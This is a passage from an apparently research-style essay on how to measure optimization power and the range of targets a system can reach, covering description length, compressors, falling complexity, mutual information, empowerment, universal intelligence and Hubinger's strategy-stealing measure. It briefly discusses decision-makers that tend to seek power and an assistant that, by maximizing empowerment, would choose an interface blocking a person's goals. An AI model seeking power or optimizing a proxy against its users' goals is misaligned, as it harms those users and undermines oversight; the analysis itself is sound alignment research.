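Yudkowsky admits that the requirement depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind could predict a human brain from its moving parts without mentioning goals. A second weakness is that, in the ideal theory, mentioning goals can't shorten a description by much. *Optimization, speculations on the X and only X problem* notes that the set of all programs and the set of all optimizers each contain a shrunken copy of the other, because some programs are optimizers and some optimizers have the goal of matching a given program's output. The best description with goals and the best one without them therefore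 differ in length by at most a constant, which again depends on the language. For the description with goals to be clearly better, we have to count something besides length, such as the time it takes to work out a prediction.

### What survives when we have to compute it

No program can calculate the ideal description length of every string. If one could, we could use it to write a program that finds and prints the first string whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. But that program would itself be a description of the string, and it would be far shorter than a million bits.

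The guarantee against chance doesn't require the shortest description. If the target is a single outcome, we can use a compression program's output as the description, and if it includes more than one outcome, we can use any definition of it written in the chosen language. The guarantee holds for a compression program if we choose the program in advance and none of its outputs is the beginning of another.

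A second approach is to give every program a time limit, say a million steps, and use the shortest one that finishes. We can compute this length by running all the short programs and seeing what they print, although checking every program of 40 bits could take about a trillion runs. The guarantee also holds here, provided we set the limit beforehand. Raising the limit never increases the length, and the length eventually reaches the ideal value, but we have no general way of knowing when it has.

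Both substitutes can miss patterns. An ordinary compressor cannot shorten the first million binary digits of pi, although a short program can print them all. A positive net score is still good evidence against chance, but a score of zero may only mean that the compressor missed a pattern.

No compressor we can build will detect every pattern. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents an argument for this that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable method of predicting the next digit, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a digit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, since we can generate it by running the method. But a compressor based on that method needs at least one bit for every digit, so it never saves anything, however long the sequence.

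The invariance theorem fails for compressors as well. Two compressors can give the digits of pi compressed lengths whose difference grows with every digit. Neth raises a related dilemma for people who defend Solomonoff prediction. They say that predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate and that we can use computable approximations, but the approximations don't always converge. For optimization power, this means that anyone who has to calculate a score can't generally rely on the third reply, that evidence eventually outweighs the constant.

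Description length removes the arbitrariness only in a limited sense. Sterkenburg shows that a predictor which combines a pool of others does worse than each of them by at most −log₂ w bits, where w is the weight it gives that member. If we pool 1,024 compressors with equal weights, the combination needs at most 10 bits more than the best of them, on any data. People who prefer different compressors can therefore agree to use the pool, and each will need at most 10 bits more than with their own.

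### Falling complexity

Altair has suggested a way to do without a target. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he proposes that a system is being objectively optimized if the Kolmogorov complexity of its state is falling, though he adds that he is still working through the mathematics. In *Draft: Detecting optimization*, he argues that humans and aliens would mostly agree about which changes call for an explanation, and he thinks this is because the state has become easier to describe. He also argues that real targets should be compressible, since an optimizer that stores its goal is only part of the system and can't hold a description as large as the whole.

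The proposal is closer to net optimization power than it looks. If all states are equally likely, reducing the state's complexity by 10 bits raises the best net score over all orderings by about 10, because that score measures how much we can compress the outcome.

This measure works well in some of the hard cases involving the register. If a machine clears a random register to zeros, the complexity falls and the machine gets credit. If the register jams at 01101000111010110010, the new contents are about as complex as the old, so the machine gets no credit.

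Altair's own example of low complexity is an ice cube, which is simpler than the same amount of water because its molecules sit in a regular lattice. Based on the heat water gives off as it freezes, it loses about 3.8 bits of entropy per molecule, or some 2 × 10²⁴ bits for an 18-gram cube. Freezing therefore counts as a large amount of optimization, and the amount is the same whether the water freezes in a pond or in a freezer designed for the purpose. Altair would probably accept this, since in the discussion of *Draft: Introduction to optimization* he treats optimization as weaker than agency and includes balls that roll into basins. But the measure also implies that someone who thaws a frozen pipe is doing the opposite of optimizing, which is harder to accept.

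The larger difficulty is deciding where the system ends. The heat from the freezing water goes into the air, and the air gains at least as much disorder as the water loses. Ebtekar and Hutter prove a version of the second law of thermodynamics for individual states, in which the algorithmic entropy of an isolated system seldom decreases. In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C concludes that an agent can simplify only a part of the world. It can do this by releasing waste heat, recording the disorder in its own memory, or using information it already has about that part. Altair describes optimization as something a whole system does. But by his criterion an isolated system almost never optimizes as a whole, so someone has to choose which part to measure, and a measurer who wants a high score can choose only the ice.

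The level of detail in the description matters too. *The First Law of Complexodynamics*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, observes that we can specify a deterministic system's exact state by giving its initial state and the number of steps since then. Its complexity can therefore grow no faster than the logarithm of time, or by about 100 bits after 10³⁰ steps. If the laws are reversible, the complexity can't fall any faster either. To find a drop of 10²⁴ bits in the ice, we have to leave out the surroundings or describe the molecules coarsely.

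When people build things on purpose, they sometimes lower complexity and sometimes raise it. A builder who turns scattered lumber into a house probably lowers the complexity of the lumber, because the plans are shorter than a list of where every board was lying. A sculptor who starts with a smooth block of marble raises its complexity. A machine that writes the solution to a puzzle into a blank register also raises complexity, as would a system that solved Ord's second task by writing a song to an empty disk. If the system later erased the song, the erasure would count as the optimization under the proposal.

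Altair has a partial answer, because an intricate result can have a short description. The shortest round trip through 1,000 towns looks irregular, and listing the towns in order takes about 8,500 bits, but anyone who has the map can specify the route as "the shortest round trip". In the same way, the single best state under any ordering is never much more complex than the ordering. Dingle and Hutter (2026) similarly argue that, under certain circumstances, the best solutions to optimization problems are more likely to have low complexity.

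So a process that reaches the one best state for a simple goal will lower the complexity if it starts from a messy state. This doesn't help when many states are good enough, as with songs, or when the starting state is simpler than the goal. In a follow-up, *Draft: Inferring minimizers*, Altair asks how complexity should apply to the path a system takes over time. Altair begins to sort orderings by whether they have a lowest element, but stops before giving a rule.

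## Measuring the range of targets a system can reach

People often call a system powerful because it can reach many different targets, and Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence also requires breadth. Splitting one target into several inflates a claim of breadth more easily than any other claim, because a list of the states a system has reached doesn't show whether anyone could choose among them. On such a list, the ten-zeros machine looks the same as the one that writes ten zeros followed by whatever ten digits a user requests.

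To tell them apart, we have to record what each machine was asked to do as well as what it did. If we draw a ten-digit request at random and record it before each run, the measurer can't choose a target to fit the result.

### Dividing the score into narrowness and range

We can split a system's score into a part that depends on the commands it receives and a part that doesn't. Let G be the command and X the outcome. As before, p is the baseline distribution. Let q_g be the distribution of outcomes when the command is g, and let q be the pooled distribution, which we see if we record many outcomes but not the commands.

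The derivation needs two quantities. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q_g‖p), which we have already used to measure disturbance. It is the average of log₂ (q_g(x)/p(x)) over the outcomes of command g. If a command confines the outcomes to a target and leaves their relative odds unchanged, this divergence equals the optimization power of hitting that target. The other quantity is the mutual information between the command and the outcome:

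I(G;X) = Σ_g P(g) Σ_x q_g(x) log₂ (q_g(x)/q(x))

This is the average number of bits we learn about the outcome from knowing the command. It is zero if the outcomes have the same distribution for every command.

For every command and outcome, q_g(x)/p(x) equals q_g(x)/q(x) multiplied by q(x)/p(x). If we take logarithms and average over commands and outcomes, we get

Σ_g P(g) D(q_g‖p) = D(q‖p) + I(G;X)

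The left side is the outcomes' divergence from the baseline, averaged over commands. On the right, D(q‖p) measures narrowness, or how far the pooled outcomes differ from the baseline. I(G;X) measures range, or how much the command determines the outcome. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses the same identity as a step in a proof about human power.

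The table applies it to six register machines. Each receives a random ten-digit request for the last half of the register.

| Machine | Narrowness | Range | Total | Last ten digits match the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 run in 1,024 |
| Ten zeros, rest random | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 run in 1,024 |
| All zeros | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 run in 1,024 |
| Ten random digits, then the request | 0 | 10 | 10 | Always |
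| Ten zeros, then the request | 10 | 10 | 20 | Always |
| Ten zeros, then the request with 0s and 1s swapped | 10 | 10 | 20 | Never |

The ten-zeros machine scores 10 + 0, and the machine that obeys all 1,024 requests scores 10 + 10. The total alone would hide some of these differences, because a machine that always writes zeros also scores 20, but all 20 bits measure narrowness.

Range has an advantage over all the earlier scores because its formula contains neither a baseline nor a preference ordering. If a measurer adds ten unchanging bits to the register and counts all their values as equally likely, every machine's narrowness goes up by 10 but its range stays the same. However, range does depend on how often we give each command.

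### Commands that the system can't tell apart

Someone could try to inflate the range by inventing more commands. Suppose a machine responds to the group a command belongs to, C, and ignores any difference in wording within the group. Once we know the group, the exact command tells us nothing more about the outcome. It follows that

I(G;X) ≤ I(C;X) ≤ log₂(number of groups)

The first step is an instance of the data-processing inequality, which holds that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The ten-zeros machine responds the same way to every command, so all commands fall into one group and the machine's range is zero, even if we define a separate command for each of its 1,024 possible outputs. Splitting the outcomes more finely doesn't increase the range either, because the finer details of the output don't depend on the command.

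Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a version of this for people pursuing goals. They show that if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, the mutual information between a person's goal and the events that follow is at most one bit. According to the paper, the language model Claude carried out the derivations, but this one is short enough to check by hand.

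Extra commands can still change the score by changing how often each behaviour occurs. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. The mutual information is only about 0.08 bits if the agent chooses all 100 equally often, but 1 bit if it chooses the remaining action half the time. Adding synonyms doesn't change the score if we divide the original command's frequency among them, or if we always use the frequencies that give the highest score.

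### Whether the system does what it is asked

The last machine in the table scores as well as the obedient one but never produces the requested digits. Mutual information measures whether different commands lead to different outcomes, so swapping the outcomes doesn't change it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this in general. In their smallest example, a person has two possible goals, and an interface achieves the intended one 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. The mutual information is 0.9 bits. Rewiring the interface so that each goal produces the other's result doesn't change that figure, even though the person then never gets what they want.

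A user who discovers that the register machine swaps its digits can ask for the opposite ones. A machine that scrambles the 1,024 requests arbitrarily is harder to correct, because the user needs a translation list that takes nearly 8,800 bits to specify. The user has real control over the scrambled machine only if somebody supplies that list.

Heitzig and Potham measure the number of goals that a person can attain. Their formula is

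power = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ

Here C(g) is roughly the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that a choice between two certain results counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. Someone who can choose among k goals and attain any of them with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. Without the discount, a user of the obedient register machine has 10 bits, and a user of the scrambled one who doesn't know the code gets no credit.

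This formula also resists the original splitting trick. The ten-zeros machine reaches each of its 1,024 states with probability 1/1,024, and with ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour, those states together count for less than one goal that is certain to be reached. But overlapping goals can inflate the score. For example, the ten-zeros machine always attains all ten of the goals "starts with at least one zero", "starts with at least two zeros" and so on up to ten, so its user gets log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, without having any choice.

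A lower limit that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive for the mutual information handles both problems. It compares how often the system meets the request with how often it would have met a different request by accident:

I(G;X) ≥ P log₂ (P/r) + (1 − P) log₂ ((1 − P)/(1 − r))

P is the fraction of runs that meet the request. To get r, we divide the average number of possible requests that an outcome satisfies by the total number of requests, which must all be equally likely. For the obedient machine, P is 1 and r is 1/1,024, so the limit is 10 bits. If the machine works only half the time and otherwise writes random digits, the limit is about 4 bits. For the ten overlapping goals, P and r are both 1, so the limit is zero. For the machine that swaps its digits, the limit is about 0.0014 bits because the machine misses the request more reliably than chance would, so we should also check that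 P is greater than r.

The limit is also much easier to estimate than the mutual information itself. Suppose we try each of the 1,024 requests once on the ten-zeros machine. Each request then has only one recorded outcome, so it looks as if the request determined the outcome. Calculating the mutual information directly from these records would give about 9.2 bits, when the true value is zero. This is another way of fitting the target to the result, and adding more distinct requests makes it worse. The success rate is much less prone to this error. About one of the 1,024 runs would match its request, as we should expect by chance.

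### Other measures of range

*Empowerment* is an older measure that uses mutual information. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations, which is the highest mutual information between them that can be reached by varying how often the agent takes each action. Jung and colleagues describe it informally as the logarithm of the effective number of states the agent can bring about. In their simulation of a taxi on a five-by-five grid, the taxi's empowerment over three steps ranges from the equivalent of about 5 distinct results to about 16. Empowerment is generally low in the corners, where walls limit the taxi's movement, and higher where a passenger is waiting, because the taxi can do something there that it can't do elsewhere.

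Empowerment uses the best frequencies, so adding actions that all do the same thing doesn't affect it. But it concerns what an agent could do with its own actions, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses, rather than what the agent does on request. If the ten-zeros machine chooses its last ten digits itself, it has 10 bits of empowerment and its user has none. If we treat the user's requests as the actions, empowerment becomes our measure of range, calculated with the most favourable request frequencies.

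Even then, high empowerment need not mean that a person can attain their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with the mutual information between goals and outcomes in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which every outcome was a possible goal. The same state scored highest on both measures in only 58% of the environments.

Legg and Hutter's measure, which they set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), averages an agent's success over all computable environments. An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the rewards define the goal, so the tester can set a new goal without having to explain it in words. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

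Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. The weights 2^(−K(μ)) have a finite sum and favour simple environments.

These weights limit what anyone can gain by splitting a task. If a game takes K bits to describe, 1,024 variants that each take 10 more bits have a total weight of 1,024 × 2^(−K−10), or 2^(−K), the same as the original game. An agent that masters them all at most doubles its credit. The measure also penalizes specialists. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, while Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules. *Universal Intelligence* ranks Deep Blue below a program that only remembers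 which action has brought the most reward after each observation.

The formula has no baseline, so every agent gets full credit for environments that give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Subtracting the score of an agent that acts at random would correct this. The bias toward simple environments is harder to remove. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. The exact cutoff depends on the language, but there must be one, because the weights have a finite sum. The choice of language also greatly affects the score, as Leike and Hutter showed with their agent that does nothing. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the right choice of reference machine can make the score depend almost entirely on any single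 environment we like.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) defines retargetability more loosely than we have so far. Take a decision procedure with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function, and two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement of the parameter turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. In the paper's example, the video game character Pac-Man can die at once (A) or survive to eat a cherry or an apple (B). Suppose he picks the outcome with the highest utility, and death has utility 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes him choose the cherry. Of the six ways to assign these numbers, two make him choose death and four make him survive.

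By this definition, a procedure that ignores its parameter and picks one of the three outcomes at random also counts as retargetable. It never favours death over survival, so no setting needs to be changed. Yet its range is zero, because the parameter has no effect on the outcome. This makes the definition unsuitable for measuring obedience, though it isn't a mistake in the paper, which is about which outcomes a procedure favours under most settings.

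The ratio in the paper's main result also depends on how outcomes are split. If n rearrangements turn each setting that favours A into distinct settings that favour B, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example, n rises from two to three if we count red and green apples as separate outcomes and let their utilities differ. If we instead divide death into enough kinds, most settings will favour dying. Turner and Tadepalli treat the list of outcomes as given, which is reasonable when the game fixes it.

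In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed comparing a system's optimization power across a set of goals. His post, *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, starts by measuring a whole system instead of a single action. It compares the system with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction q of the options available under a baseline. If the quantilizer does as well as the system, the system's optimization power is −log₂ q. The post defines q as the smallest fraction that does at least as well, but Hubinger must mean the largest, because any smaller fraction would also do at least as well. With eight equally likely states and utilities from 0 to 7, a system that always reaches X6, the state with utility 6, does as well as a random choice from the best three does on average, so it scores about 1.4 bits, compared with 2 under Yudkowsky's formula.

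Hubinger worried about AI systems that serve some of our values much better than others. He imagined one that does whatever Google's chief executive asks but is much better at making money for the company than at improving the world. The other values could then lose out even though the system tries to do as it is told. He therefore wanted the standard deviation of optimization power across goals to be small.

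A small standard deviation means that a system serves its goals about equally well, but it doesn't measure how well. Suppose the goals are the 1,024 states that begin with ten zeros. The ten-zeros machine produces the requested state once in 1,024 runs. A random choice from the best 1/1,024 of all states would do equally well, so the machine scores 10 bits for every goal. The obedient machine scores 20 bits for each. The standard deviation is zero for both machines, but their averages differ by exactly the 10 bits of range.

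Hubinger uses a universal prior as the baseline, so a policy that needs a longer program earns more bits. Suppose the same 500-bit search method pursues two goals, one that takes 100 bits to write into the program and one that takes 1,000. If no shorter programs do as well, the two versions score about 600 and 1,500 bits, although the method is equally good at both. Vanessa Kosoy, whose definition of goal-directed intelligence also penalizes complex goals, suggested in the comments subtracting the description length of each goal, which brings both scores back to 500. Hubinger agreed.

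Another commenter wasn't sure that we should correct for this difference. A program with its goal written into the code doesn't serve other goals as it stands, even if it would be easy to change, and the commenter thought the definition should reflect that. This seems right for a finished program but not for the training procedure that produced it, which can produce a program with a different goal next time. A further comment under *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* proposed recording how much a system must be changed to retarget it. That would distinguish a system that accepts new goals on request from one that an engineer has to rebuild.

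### The printer that can print any page

A sheet of A4 paper at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million dots. If a printer can make each one black or white on command, its range is about 8.7 million bits. A household robot that reliably carries out any of 1,000 requests has a range of about 10 bits, yet most people would call it more capable than the printer.

Armstrong's printer scored highly because of numbers it could have printed but didn't. This printer prints whichever page we request. It distinguishes all the commands, always follows them, and almost never meets a request by accident, so none of the earlier corrections lowers its score. Mutual information excludes distinctions that a system can't follow, but it counts the rest in full even if nobody cares about them.

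Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a similar case. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One interface blocks the goals but lets the person flip any of seven unrelated switches, which gives them 9 bits of empowerment. Another freezes the switches and lets them attain whichever goal they choose, but gives them only 3.7 bits. An assistant that tried to maximize the person's empowerment would pick the first interface.

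The score also depends on how finely we distinguish the outcomes. At 600 dots per inch, the printer's range rises to about 35 million bits, even if no reader can see the difference. Jung and colleagues note that in a continuous world without randomness, actions usually lead to at least minutely different states, so empowerment always takes its maximum value. They therefore add random noise to the simulation, which amounts to choosing how small a difference counts.

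We could give simple outcomes more weight, as Legg and Hutter do with environments. This would keep the total finite, but it would favor the wrong pages. A blank page or a row of stripes would get a large weight, while a particular business letter that takes 4,000 bits to describe would get only 2^(−4,000), so a printer that couldn't print the letter would lose almost nothing from its total. A complex outcome can also have a short description. A commenter under Hubinger's post imagined someone in a very simple universe writing down a policy in a prominent place. "Whatever is written there" would then be a short description of the policy, even if it ran to trillions of pages.

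A second option is to count only effects far from the system. If a command influences distant events only through the printed page, the data-processing inequality implies that the command can't have more mutual information with those events than with the page. A command whose page goes straight into a drawer would score very little, while one that moves an army would keep much of its score. Placing the target close to the system's own actions can raise MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, and counting only distant effects would discourage measurers from doing so.

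But a television mast can put any of an enormous number of pictures on screens hundreds of kilometres away, so it raises the same problem as the printer. Counting only distant effects would also leave out the most important effects of a heart pacemaker, which happen within a few centimetres. Nor does distance remove trivial differences, because each printed page reflects light slightly differently, which slightly changes the motion of molecules elsewhere. To ignore those changes, we again have to decide how large a difference must be to count.

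The most convincing reply is to count only the differences that matter to a stated user. If an office uses the printer for 100 standard letters, all equally often, and accepts any legible copy, the printer's range for that office is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) allows for this choice with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state an agent wants to control. In Hubinger's measure, the goals should be values we might want AI systems to pursue. Heitzig and Potham also take the set of goals as an input, and suggest deriving it from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so that nobody has to guess what a particular person wants.

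A measurer could still pad the user's list. If the measurer divides each letter into 1,024 versions with slightly different margins, the printer will follow every instruction and its score will rise by 10 bits. We can prevent this by letting the user decide which versions are interchangeable and taking the frequencies from records of the user's past requests. The measurer then has little left to choose except the user, but that choice can change the score enormously. The same printer that scores 6.6 bits for the office could score millions for an artist who cares about every dot.
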